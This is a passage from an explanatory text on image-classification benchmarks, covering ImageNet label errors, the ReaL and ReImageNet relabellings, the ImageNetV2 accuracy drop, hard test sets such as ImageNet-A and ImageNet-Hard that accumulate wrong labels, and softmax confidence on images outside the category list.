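ImageNet's instructions told workers to ignore any objects in the picture other than the one they were checking for. Tsipras and colleagues found that 2,156 of their 10,000 photos showed objects from at least two ImageNet categories. In 650 of these, most workers thought the main object was not the labelled one. For example, ImageNet has one category for the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, and another for military uniforms. If a search for the helmet found a photo of a soldier wearing one, the photo is labelled "pickelhaube", even if the uniform fills most of the picture.

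Top-1 accuracy counts "military uniform" as a mistake here. Every classifier the team tested scored at least about 10 points lower on photos with several objects, and the gap almost disappeared when the team accepted the name of any object in the photo.

The classifiers still matched the ImageNet label much more often than if they had named one of the objects at random. They had apparently learned which of several correct names ImageNet was likely to have recorded. If photos labelled "pickelhaube" often show a uniform but photos labelled "military uniform" rarely show a pickelhaube, then "pickelhaube" is the better guess for a photo that shows both.

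Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, measured this by relabelling the validation photos with every valid name they could find. Of the photos labelled "desktop computer", 87% also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. A program that chose among the valid names at random would match the original label 29.9% of the time, while two of the best classifiers of the day matched it 71.1% of the time. The extra 41 points don't help someone who wants to find monitors in their own photos. Across 253 categories with this kind of ambiguity, the best classifiers generally matched the original label more often than random choice among the valid names would, so part of the progress on ImageNet came from learning patterns in how its photos were labelled.

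### Experts check the wild animals

Wild animals make up 269 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) had 20 experts with at least graduate-level training in the animals concerned check the labels of all 13,450 validation photos in these categories. The experts answered yes, no or maybe to whether each label was correct. Two or three experts, working separately, judged each group of animals, except for one of the two sets of birds, which had a single judge. The majority answer decided each case, and ties counted in favour of the label, so the resulting error rate is more likely to be too low than too high.

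The experts found that 12.3% of the wild animal photos had wrong labels. This is hard to reconcile with the ImageNet team's own check, which found only 5 errors in 1,500 photos. A random sample of that size would include about 400 photos of wild animals, and at the experts' rate about 50 of those would have wrong labels.

Error rates varied widely between categories. The rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. Fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong in 65% of the bird categories, while more than 25% were wrong in 40% of the reptile categories. In 16 categories at least half of the labels were wrong, and in five of those at least 90% were. A few bad categories can greatly raise a group's average. Goldfinch alone accounts for 45 of the roughly 200 mislabelled bird photos.

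| Category | Wrong labels | What many of the wrong photos showed |
|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | Domestic ferrets, mostly indoors |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch (the European species) | 90% | American goldfinches |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |
| Crane | 22% | Herons and egrets |

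A search followed by a yes/no question is likely to produce these errors. The black-footed ferret is rare and nocturnal, so a search for it mostly finds pet ferrets, and a worker who sees a ferret answers yes. The name "kit fox" is also ambiguous, because any young fox is called a kit.

The training photos came from the same process, so they probably include pet ferrets too. A network that learns to label pet ferrets as black-footed ferrets will score well on this category, while a program that correctly distinguished the two species would be marked correct on at most 2 of the 50 photos.

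Correcting the labels wouldn't fix everything, because the experts found that 11.9% of the categories overlapped with another and 11.5% had no clear definition. "Tusker" means an elephant with long tusks, and most tuskers are African elephants, which have their own category. One expert wrote at length about "cricket", because British speakers call katydids bush-crickets, although he didn't regard them as crickets.

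A test set can be a poor test even when its labels are correct. All 50 photos labelled "jay" show jays, but 62% of them show the blue jay, one of 49 species worldwide, so a perfect score for "jay" is weak evidence that a classifier can recognise the other species. In five categories of fish, including tench and sturgeon, 61.6% of the photos include people, usually anglers holding the fish. An angler's hands could be a spurious cue for these fish, as grass was for sheep.

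### ReaL, the relabelling of 2020

Beyer and colleagues called their new labels ReaL, for "reassessed labels". They used six classifiers to suggest names for each photo. When all six agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without human review, which settled about half of the photos. For each of the other 24,889 photos, five crowd workers judged up to eight names side by side. A statistical method then combined the votes, giving less weight to workers who seemed to make more errors.

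For animals, the original label counted as a sixth vote, on the grounds that it indirectly drew on expert websites. The later wildlife audit suggests this was a mistake, since the original label for a pet ferret adds a vote for the wrong species. Keeping a label whenever the classifiers agree has a similar weakness, because classifiers trained on ImageNet's mistakes may all repeat them. ReaL is therefore probably better at finding missing objects than at finding species labels that are wrong.

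The team ended up with 57,553 labels for 46,837 photos and left out the other 3,163, which got no label. An answer is right if it matches any of a photo's labels. By this standard, the original labels are right 90.02% of the time, and two classifiers did slightly better, with 90.54% and 90.55%. These classifiers matched what crowd workers would accept slightly more often than ImageNet's own labels did, but that is weak evidence of accuracy where the workers can't tell the species apart.

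The field's progress also looks smaller on ReaL. Among the weaker half of the classifiers that Beyer and colleagues compared, each extra point on the original labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on ReaL, compared with only 0.51 among the stronger half. This drop would be expected if the later classifiers were partly learning habits in the original labelling, although errors in ReaL could also hold back the best scores.

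The same team tested whether cleaner training labels would help. They trained a strong classifier on nine tenths of the training photos, had it label the remaining tenth, and repeated this for each tenth in turn. They then removed the roughly 10% of photos where the classifier disagreed with the original label. They also replaced softmax with separate yes/no outputs. With both changes and long training, a ResNet-50 scored 78.5% on the original test labels, compared with 75.9% for standard training of the same length. Most of this gain came from removing photos, even though the classifier that chose them had learned from the faulty labels.

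### ReImageNet

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, started over on all 50,000 photos. They had already relabelled 625 categories, and the rest proved harder than they expected. Instead of using a crowd, they trained seven annotators, who worked through groups of related categories. An annotator looked through each category's photos and wrote a working definition before labelling anything. The annotator then drew a box around each object that belonged to an ImageNet category, with suggestions from a detection program and a CLIP-type model.

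According to the new labels, called ReImageNet, about 12% of the original labels are wrong. This includes the 3.8% of photos that show nothing from any ImageNet category. The other 8% show something from an ImageNet category, but not the one they were labelled with.

A third of the photos (33.3%) have several valid labels, compared with 14.9% in ReaL and 21.6% in Tsipras and colleagues' sample, so the share depends a lot on how hard annotators look. Volkov's annotators at first labelled every object they could find, including a sock a few dozen pixels high in a photo of a fountain. The team later limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight, because the labels had depended on how long each annotator searched.

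The table gives top-1 accuracy on the 48,114 photos with at least one valid label. The chat models answered freely instead of choosing from a list.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Chat model | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 |
| Qwen3-VL | Chat model | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 |
| Gemma 4 | Chat model | 69.48% | 74.87% | +5.39 |
| SigLIP2-g | CLIP type | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 |
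| EffNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 |
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 |

The new scores are not comparable with those in older papers because the new test is more lenient. If a photo shows a heron beside a boat and the original label was "boat", the answer "heron" used to be wrong and is now right. The same applies to a third of the photos. The test also treats names such as "laptop" and "notebook" as equivalent, and it leaves out the 1,886 photos without a valid label. Leaving out those photos alone raises GPT-5.4's score from 71.32% to 72.54%.

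For a stricter test, Volkov and colleagues cut the photos into 38,628 pieces that each contain exactly one labelled object. EVA-02 scored 77.81% on these pieces, compared with 91.43% on whole photos. But this test isn't equivalent to the old one either, because many of the objects are small and cropping removes part of their surroundings.

EVA-02 gained almost nothing from the more lenient rules, probably because it repeats many of ImageNet's labelling mistakes. It matched the original label on about 43,940 photos in total, but gave an acceptable answer on only about 42,570 of the photos whose original label was right. The other 1,370 matches must come from the 4,150 photos where a right category existed but the original label was wrong. On at least about a third of those photos, EVA-02 therefore gave the same wrong name as ImageNet. That is too many to be luck with 1,000 names to choose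 from, so EVA-02 must have learned many of these mistakes from the training labels, unless the original labels were right after all and the new ones are wrong.

### How far to trust the new labels

None of the seven annotators was a wildlife expert, and all had a European background. They looked up species on iNaturalist and sometimes did more research. For example, they traced one photo labelled as a Saharan horned viper to a biologist in Utah, and this confirmed that the snake was a sidewinder, an American species that looks nearly the same. But few photos can be traced like this, and Volkov and colleagues accept that online resources may not be enough to tell very similar species apart.

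The error rate also depends on how the categories are defined. When a category's photos didn't match its name, the team preferred to change the name and keep the photos. For example, WordNet defines "ear" as a spike of grain, but most of the photos show corn. These changes turn wrong labels into right ones, so the 12% error rate would have been higher under the original definitions. The wildlife audit found a similar rate, 12.3%, but its experts judged the photos against the original names.

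Suggestions from models are another weakness. On a set of difficult photos where GPT-4o had disagreed with the annotators, the annotators accepted its answer or added it to their own about half the time. This is a good reason to show people a model's suggestions, as the team is doing in an ongoing second round of checking. But an annotator who has just read a plausible name may accept it too easily, as iNaturalist's users may do. This could explain part of the chat models' gain on the new labels, although a test that accepted only one name had also penalised their free-text answers more.

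The two relabellings often contradict each other. ReaL gives 3,583 photos a single label that differs from the original one. On these photos, EVA-02 scores 30% with ReaL's labels and 71% with ReImageNet's, leaving out photos that ReImageNet marks as having no valid category. Many answers that are wrong under ReaL must therefore be right under ReImageNet. On 6,495 other photos, for which ReaL lists several labels including the original, EVA-02's score falls from 96% with ReaL's labels to 86% with ReImageNet's. Volkov and colleagues see the first result as a sign of errors in ReaL, and suggest that stricter definitions may explain the second. That may be right, but a third group with species experts would have to judge a sample of the disputed photos to settle it.

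Because of this uncertainty, the order of two models a point apart can depend on who wrote the labels. EffNetV2, for example, is 0.3 points ahead of SigLIP2-g on the original labels but 0.8 points behind on the new ones.

### ImageNetV2, a new test set from the old recipe

Even if all the labels were correct, years of testing on the same 50,000 photos could have made scores much higher than they would be on new photos of the same kind. Researchers keep a change to a network if it raises the score, and some changes will do so only by luck on those particular photos.

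In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building a new test set, ImageNetV2, of 10,000 photos, ten per category. They searched Flickr for photos from about the same years as ImageNet's, gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same task, and had at least ten workers judge each photo. Most classifiers' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photos than on the original test set. The best classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The random error for 10,000 photos is at most about 1 point, so chance can't explain these drops.

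The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. The best classifier on the old photos came third on the new ones, in a near tie with the winner, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place. The new accuracy followed the old one closely:

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

with both in percent. A classifier that scored 80% on the old photos would get about 69% on the new ones, and one that scored 60% would get about 46%. Better classifiers therefore lost slightly less. If researchers had been fitting their networks to the old photos, the newest networks should have lost the most, because they came after the most rounds of tuning. The result doesn't exclude a form of overfitting that costs every classifier about the same.

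Recht and colleagues thought it more likely that the new photos were slightly harder, and they offered a simple model of how this could lower every score without changing the ranking. Each photo has a difficulty, and each classifier has a skill $s$. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

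where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Raising $\mu$ lowers every score, but the most skilful classifier stays on top. With $\sigma$ at 1, raising the average difficulty by 0.5 would take the best classifier from 82.9% to 72% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 42%, close to the measured results. Recht and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration.

The researchers measured a photo's difficulty by its selection frequency, the share of workers who confirmed its label, because photos that fewer workers confirm are also harder for classifiers. They made three versions of the test set from the same pool of Flickr photos and removed mislabelled photos from each by hand. In their study, the original validation photos had an average selection frequency of 71%.

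| How they chose the new photos | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original photos' frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

The score can therefore change by 14 points depending on how strictly the workers' votes filter the photos. This is about the full range of accuracy among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

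The name ImageNetV2 usually refers to the matched version. Its photos had a slightly higher selection frequency than the originals, so they should have been about equally hard to classify, but accuracy fell by almost 12 points.

### Ten votes are a noisy measure

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the two sets only appeared to match. With ten workers per photo, the measured selection frequency can be well above or below the true one, which is the share of workers who would select the photo if a very large number were asked. These errors average out to zero over all photos, but not over photos chosen for their measured frequency.

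Suppose that photos come in two kinds, clear ones that 90% of workers would confirm and doubtful ones that 50% would confirm. Clear photos make up 80% of ImageNet, which workers have already filtered, but only 20% of the unfiltered Flickr pool. If 10 workers check each photo, a doubtful photo gets exactly 7 votes about 12% of the time and a clear one about 6%. By Bayes' rule, an ImageNet photo with 7 votes has a 66% chance of being clear, and a Flickr photo with 7 votes has an 11% chance. On average, 76% of workers would confirm the ImageNet photo and 54% would confirm the Flickr photo. Replacing ImageNet photos with Flickr photos that also got 7 votes therefore makes the test set harder.

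More votes reduce the problem but never quite remove it. In the paper's own simplified model, the new test set behaves like a mixture of photos as clear as ImageNet's and photos straight from the pool. The share from the pool is

$$\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

where $n$ is the number of workers per photo, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how the true frequencies are spread in the pool. With both at 2, the share is 29% for ten workers and 9% for forty.

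To test the idea on real photos, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each photo in ImageNetV2 and in a sample of the original set. The original photos averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas the new photos had been 2 points ahead in the earlier count. Because the workers and some details of the task had changed, the team also reanalysed the earlier votes. When they repeated the matching with five votes per photo instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if their explanation is right.

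They then estimated how classifiers would have scored if the true frequencies had matched. Reweighting the photos by the 40 new votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. This correction is too small because 40 votes are still a noisy measure. A standard statistical method for removing this bias reduced the drop to 4.6 points. The team's preferred method, which fits smooth curves to the true frequencies and to accuracy at each frequency, reduced it to 3.6 points, with a margin of 1.5.

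This explanation for most of the drop is convincing, because the new votes matched its prediction and even the crudest correction removes half of the gap. The size of the remainder is less certain. The margin of 1.5 comes from resampling the data, so it doesn't cover the possibility that the fitted curves have the wrong shape. Based on the three estimates, 2 to 6 points seems a fair range. Some or all of that could come from overfitting, or from differences between the photos that selection frequency doesn't measure. Engstrom and colleagues couldn't separate the two. Years of reusing the test set seem to have inflated scores by a few points at most, unless the new photos are easier in some way that hides part of the effect.

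Wrong labels in ImageNetV2 may also contribute to the drop. Volkov and colleagues looked at photos for which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, which tend to make different mistakes, gave the same answer. That answer conflicted with the corrected ImageNet labels 4.7% of the time and with ImageNetV2's labels 11.2% of the time. If the two models are equally reliable on both sets, the difference amounts to 436 wrong labels, or about 4% of ImageNetV2. They call this a lower bound, but the two models may well share more mistakes on harder photos, in which case some of the 436 labels are right. The original set has many wrong labels too, so this estimate can't show that label errors caused any of the drop.

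The statistical explanation means that the classifiers didn't fail badly on new photos that were as clear as the old ones. But the drop in accuracy still matters to someone who wants to use a classifier. The photos in ImageNetV2 are ordinary pictures from Flickr, and most workers agreed with their labels, yet the classifiers' accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower on them than on the original test set. A person's own photos may be even harder, because no crowd has filtered them for clarity.

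## Test sets made from photographs that classifiers get wrong

Recht and colleagues tried to make the new photos in ImageNetV2 as hard as the old ones, but other researchers have looked for harder ones. If two classifiers are both right about nine photos in ten, most of the test set no longer helps to tell them apart, and some of their right answers may come from spurious cues such as the grass around a sheep. One remedy is to run a current classifier over many new photos and keep only those it gets wrong.

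### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, used this method to build ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 unaltered photos. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories so that any mistake would be a serious one, like taking a Persian cat for a candle, and not a mix-up between similar breeds such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They also avoided categories that are rare or tend to overlap, and scenery such as "valley" that is often only in the background.

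The photos came from iNaturalist, Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and the team used people's labels and tags to find candidates for each category. Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of each photo. The team discarded the photo if either network got any crop right or gave the right category more than 15% confidence. Some mix-ups, such as Persian cat and lynx, were so common that the team kept at most 15 photos of each mix-up. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the categories picked clear photos that showed only one category.

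The team downloaded 81,413 dragonfly photos from iNaturalist. The two networks failed on 8,925 of them, the limit on repeated mistakes reduced these to 1,452, and the students chose 80. The students could have found hundreds more with more time, but the first step had already removed 89% of the photos. A score on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't measure how often a classifier fails on ordinary dragonfly photos.

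Most classifiers of the time correctly classified at least 90% of ordinary ImageNet photos from the 200 categories. The networks used as filters were bound to score about zero on ImageNet-A, so only other networks' scores are informative. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.2%, AlexNet 1.8%, and the best network in the study, a vision transformer, 28.2%. The team estimated that its graduate students could get about 90% right. Pre-training a ResNet-50 on a collection ten times as large raised its score only to 11.4%. Fine-tuning one on four fifths of ImageNet-A did not clearly improve its score on the remaining fifth, which suggests that the photos don't all cause errors for the same few reasons.

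Scores have since risen much higher. A CLIP-type model described in *Perception Encoder* (2025) reached 89.0% zero-shot. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 103 public classifiers on a random sample of 600 ImageNet-A photos, and the best scored 91.5%, about the same as the graduate students.

### Branches without monkeys

After looking at tens of thousands of candidate photos, Hendrycks and colleagues described some typical mistakes. Many resemble the mistake of seeing sheep in empty fields. The networks associated leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys, hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, and snow with shovels. They also seemed to rely too much on colour and texture. The team tested this on one photo that a network had labelled "banana" with high confidence. When they changed the photo's colours, the network gave the right answer.

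Other mistakes are harder to explain. Networks classified photos of a swimming American alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel, and the answer changed erratically from frame to frame. An alligator in the water may show only a strip of rough skin, so the networks may have had little besides texture to use. The team chose all these examples by eye and didn't count how many of the 7,500 photos each cue explains.

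A simpler cause of some of the difficulty is that the object is often small and near the centre, so the standard crop includes a lot of distracting scenery. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58% just by enlarging each photo and keeping only the middle. Guo found a similar pattern when he applied ImageNet-A's filter to ImageNet's own photos. In the correctly labelled photos that passed, the object covered a median of 21% of the picture, compared with 44% for all photos in the same categories.

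### ImageNet-Hard and its 324 crops

Taesiri and colleagues wanted photos that are hard to classify even when the object is well framed. Their program resizes each photo to 36 sizes, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels. At each size, it cuts out a 224-by-224-pixel square at nine positions, which makes 324 crops. If the photo shows a small heron in one corner, at least one crop will probably show the heron large and near the centre.

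A ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of ImageNet's photos correctly with the standard crop, and 96.8% correctly with at least one of the 324 crops. AlexNet's figure rose from 56.2% to 90.0%. No classifier could reach the higher figures in use, because somebody has to know the right answer to choose the crop. Even a program that picked 324 of the 1,000 categories at random would include the right one 32.4% of the time. But the method makes sense as a filter, because a photo that is misclassified in every crop is unlikely to be hard only because of its framing.

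The team used a CLIP model as the filter and kept an image only if the model failed on every crop. The candidates came from ImageNet, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and three other collections, including one of black-and-white sketches, along with copies of ImageNet photos with artificial fog, snow, blur and similar disturbances. The filter left 13,925 images. The team deleted 295 that were impossible to classify, such as a completely black image labelled "great white shark". Students then checked 3,133 doubtful labels, and the team removed another 2,280 images as a result. It dropped 370 more because of near-synonyms such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". The remaining 10,980 images became ImageNet-Hard.

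The best classifier in the study scored 39.0% on this set, compared with 88.4% on ImageNet. The CLIP model used as the filter scored 1.9%, and a version of it for larger images scored 2.0%. AlexNet scored 7.3%, although it is 19 points worse than the CLIP model on ordinary ImageNet photos. It did better here only because the team had removed every photo that the CLIP model could classify correctly.

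The same problem also affects CounterAnimal, and it can give two equally accurate classifiers very different scores. Suppose each classifier misses 1,000 of 10,000 photos, and 600 of those mistakes are shared. On a test set made of the first one's mistakes, the first scores 0% and the second 40%. If the test set were made of the second one's mistakes instead, the scores would be reversed.

### Wrong labels survive the filter

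A classifier is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the label is wrong. If ImageNet has a photo of an egret labelled "crane" and a classifier answers "egret", the filter counts that answer as a mistake. Better classifiers that later give the same answer are marked wrong too. Builders of hard sets know that some labels are wrong, and Taesiri and colleagues estimated that 14.7% of theirs still were after cleaning.

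In a preprint dated November 2026, Guo measures how strongly this kind of filter favours wrong labels by running classifiers on ImageNet's validation photos and checking the original labels against the ReImageNet labels by Volkov and colleagues. Guo found 1,892 photos that all 66 supervised classifiers in the study, meaning networks trained on ImageNet's labels, got wrong. The ReImageNet annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and the original label was wrong for 61% of those, compared with 11.1% for the whole validation set.

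The formula behind this is short. Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, $f$ the share of all photos that survive the filter, and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled photos that survive it. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

$$e_{\text{survivors}} = \frac{e \times c}{f}$$

The 1,892 photos are 3.8% of the collection, so 61% = 11.1% × $c$ / 3.8%, which makes $c$ about 21%. For correctly labelled photos, which are 39% of the survivors and 88.9% of the collection, the same calculation gives 39% × 3.8% / 88.9%, or about 1.7%. A wrongly labelled photo was therefore about 12 times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one.

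The other 79% of the wrongly labelled photos were left out because at least one of the 66 classifiers gave the same wrong label as ImageNet. If the classifiers had never repeated ImageNet's mistakes, all the wrongly labelled photos would have stayed in and made up almost nine tenths of the resulting set.

Wrong labels become more common as the filter becomes stricter:

| Photos that survive | Number | Share with a wrong label |
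|---|---|---|
| All validation photos | 50,000 | 11.1% |
| Missed by one ResNet-50 | about 11,500 | 28% |
| Missed by at least 40 of the 66 classifiers | 7,303 | 38% |
| Missed by at least 50 | 5,735 | 42% |
| Missed by all 66 | 1,892 | 61% |

When the number of photos a classifier gets wrong halves, the share of them with wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4. A curve fitted to these 66 classifiers also predicted this share for two other families of models, including CLIP-type ones, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points. Test sets made with better classifiers therefore have a larger share of wrong labels. Of the validation photos that AlexNet gets wrong, 18% have a wrong label, compared with 42% for the most accurate of the 66.

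The problem also occurs with cleaner collections. Only 0.8% of the labels are wrong in the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, but about half of the 13 to 36 pictures that passed the strictest filters had wrong labels. On ImageNetV2, 67% of the photos that all 66 classifiers got wrong had wrong labels, well above the 46% that the curve predicted.

Even the remaining photos with correct labels are often not what someone building a test set wants. Of the 1,833 photos, 26% are correctly labelled but show several objects from ImageNet's list, so a classifier may have failed by naming another one. Only 11%, about 200 photos, show a single correctly labelled object that none of the classifiers could name.

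The 61% depends on the new labels being right. With the ReaL labels from 2020, the figure is 69%, but the two sets agree on only 86% of photos about whether the original label was right. Names suggested by models may also have influenced the people who wrote both sets, especially on photos that every classifier gets "wrong". Even if a third of the labels counted as wrong were right, about 41% would still be wrong, more than three times the overall rate. Guo is the only author and hasn't released the code or data yet, so nobody else has been able to check the calculations. The basic effect is still hard to doubt, because a classifier's correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong.

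### Why ImageNet-A has so few wrong labels

ImageNet-A doesn't seem to be full of wrong labels, although this reasoning suggests it should be. Guo had one volunteer check 200 of its photos without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer reached a decision on 140 and found 10% of those labels wrong, with a 95% interval of 5 to 16%. ImageNet's rate of wrong labels is 11.1%, or 6.5% for the 200 categories in ImageNet-A, and both figures are within that interval.

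This is a small check by one person. If all 60 undecided labels were right, the rate of wrong labels would be 7%, and if all were wrong, it would be 37%. The volunteer also missed some wrong labels in a separate test with known answers, and correcting for that gives 14%. Guo also tried two current chat models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, counting a label as wrong only if both marked it wrong. They found only one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer had found.

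The short list of categories is one reason ImageNet-A's filter did less damage. Guo applied a simplified version of the filter to ImageNet's photos from the 200 categories, and 2.3% of them survived. The curve predicts that about 60% of the labels will be wrong after such a strict filter, but only 24% were. A classifier limited to 200 names can't make mistakes that involve the other 800, so far fewer photos survive, and the limit apparently removes correctly and wrongly labelled ones at about the same rate. When the classifier could choose from all 1,000 names, 6.9% of the photos survived and 28% of those had wrong labels, close to the curve.

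The remaining difference, between 24% and about 10%, may be due to the graduate students, whose check wasn't part of this simulation. The comparison can't prove this, because the original photos came from other sites too. *AdVQA*, a collection of questions about photos, gives the explanation some support. Its builders kept questions that a model had answered wrongly, but other people also had to judge each question valid. Fewer than half of the ten people answering agreed on any one answer for 10.5% of the questions, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2, an ordinary collection of this kind, although Guo had expected more disagreement in AdVQA. The two collections have different questions and photos, but careful checking after the filter seems to help.

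If 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score about 90%, and the best classifier has already reached that limit with 91.5%. The interval for the share of wrong labels is 5 to 16%, so the limit could be anywhere from 84% to 95%. Differences of a few points between today's best models on ImageNet-A are therefore very weak evidence that one is better than another.

### A third of the answers wrong, but nearly the same score

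ImageNet-Hard has more wrong labels. About half of its images come from ImageNet's validation set, and Guo could compare 5,464 of these with the new labels. For 32% of them, none of the accepted answers is correct, which is about twice the error rate the builders estimated for the whole set. The same volunteer checked a sample of the other half and found the labels wrong for 41% of the 143 images he or she could decide on, though some of those may just show objects that people can't recognise. The two halves together suggest that about 36% of the labels are wrong, so a classifier that was always right would score at most about 64%. The best of the 103 classifiers scored 42.2%.

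With corrected labels, the best classifier's score on the 4,767 ImageNet photos that show at least one ImageNet category rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, a gain of 1.0 point with an interval of −0.2 to 2.2. The gain was small because two much larger changes almost cancelled out. 26% of the answers previously marked wrong now counted as right, which added about 9 points, while 13% of those previously marked right now counted as wrong, which removed about 8.

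The second change comes from answers that matched the original label when the picture showed no such object. The annotators found nothing from any ImageNet category in another 697 photos, yet the same classifier matched the original label on 50.8% of them. Either the annotators overlooked many objects or, more likely, the classifier had learned ImageNet's labelling patterns from the training photos, as EVA-02 seems to have done.

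A more lenient correction, which accepts the new labels as well as the original one, raises the best score on ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet half from 62.5% to 70.5%. But it also gives classifiers credit for repeating mistakes, so the 1.0-point change is the better measure of the correction's effect on this classifier. The classifiers' ranking is fairly stable, and none of the top ten moved more than two places under the stricter correction.

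Comparisons between types of model are less stable. Guo used the supervised classifiers to predict a model's ImageNet-Hard score from its ImageNet accuracy. With the original labels, 22 CLIP-type models scored on average 3.7 points below this prediction, so they looked less robust. With corrected labels for the whole set, they scored 2.1 points above it. This reversal is uncertain because many of the corrections came from the two chat models. On the ImageNet half, where people had written the corrections, the corrected labels only reduced the CLIP-type models' shortfall from 12.5 to 8.4 points.

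### What hard photos can still measure

Really hard photos do exist. Guo took the 5,735 validation photos that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed and kept only those for which both sets of new labels confirmed that the photo showed the labelled category and no other. This left 444. He then tested 36 classifiers that had played no part in the filtering:

| Photos | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
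| All validation photos | 79% |
| The 5,735 missed by at least 50 classifiers | 22% |
| The 444 with confirmed labels | 44% |

About half of the errors on the 5,735 photos were on photos with wrong labels. But on the photos with confirmed labels, the average classifier was still wrong more than half the time, and the best one scored only 70%. The check discards more than nine tenths of the photos and needs two complete relabellings. Someone collecting new photos would have to pay people to check the remaining photos by hand.

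Hard photos also make some differences between classifiers easier to see. In *Perception Encoder*, a small and a larger version of the same model score 78.4% and 83.5% on ImageNet, a gap of about 5 points. On ImageNet-A, they score 62.4% and 89.0%, a gap of almost 27. The larger version also takes in bigger images, which probably helps it recognise ImageNet-A's small objects, so the gap is probably not due only to a better understanding of odd poses or scenery.

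How much such a gap matters depends on how common hard photos are. Suppose two classifiers each label 95% of easy photos correctly, but one labels 40% of hard photos correctly and the other 80%. In a holiday album where 1 photo in 100 is hard, their overall accuracy differs by 0.4 points. For a wildlife camera that photographs half-hidden animals at dusk, the share might be 30 in 100, and the difference would be 12 points. Someone choosing between the classifiers would need a random sample of their own photos to estimate the share of hard ones, because a hard test set leaves out the easy photos.

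## Pictures that fit no category and animals altered to look wrong

ImageNet-A's photos are hard, but each is supposed to show something from ImageNet's list, so a right answer exists. People also photograph many things that no list covers, and for those photos every answer on the list is wrong. Chat models have no fixed list, but they can make a related mistake when a picture shows a familiar animal with an unusual feature, such as a fifth leg.

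### What softmax leaves out

The bicycle in the first section came out as a bird with 84% confidence because softmax uses only the differences between scores. Confidence therefore can't measure how well a photo fits the list as a whole. Suppose a classifier that knows bird, mountain and sheep gives one photo raw scores of 1, −2 and −2, and another photo 8, 5 and 5. Bird is 3 points ahead of each rival in both, so its share is the same:

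$$\frac{1}{1+2e^{-3}} \approx 0.91$$

If the raw scores measure how well a photo fits each category, the first photo is a weak match for "bird" and the second is a strong match for all three categories. The sigmoid keeps this difference, turning the first photo's scores into 73%, 12% and 12%, and the second's into 99.97%, 99.3% and 99.3%.

A classifier could keep softmax and reject any photo whose highest raw score is too low. This can work, but softmax training doesn't ensure it. Each of the second photo's three scores is 7 higher than the first photo's, but the training penalty is the same for both. The penalty also doesn't directly reward a network for giving unfamiliar photos low scores.

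Separate yes/no classifiers can all reject a picture that fits no category, but how well they do this depends on the negative examples used in training. If every training photo without a bird shows a mountain or a sheep, a bird classifier can do well by detecting a small object against the sky, and it will then accept kites and drones. More varied negative examples help, but nobody can collect photos of everything that isn't a bird.

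The more categories a system has, the harder it is to reject photos that fit none of them. Suppose a system has 1,000 yes/no classifiers, one per category, and each wrongly accepts 0.1% of such photos. If their mistakes were independent, 63% of those photos would get at least one tag. Real classifiers tend to fail on the same photos, so the true figure should be lower, but tiny error rates per category can still add up to a large one for the system.

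### Near-certain names for meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, generated images that people can't recognise as anything. Good networks of the time, trained on ImageNet or MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits), labelled these images as familiar things with 99.99% confidence. One network labelled white noise, which looks like the static on an old television, as a lion.

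For a network with 1,000 categories to give "lion" 99.99%, its raw score for "lion" has to be about 16 points higher than each of the other 999 scores, if those are equal. Softmax can turn a poor match into a high percentage, but here the raw scores also strongly favoured "lion". The network's training photos all showed real things, so training had never lowered the lion score for static.

The images came from a search for pictures that the classifier would label with high confidence, so they show that such failures exist but not how common they are. People rarely upload static to photo sites, so natural photos of things outside the classifier's categories are a more useful test.

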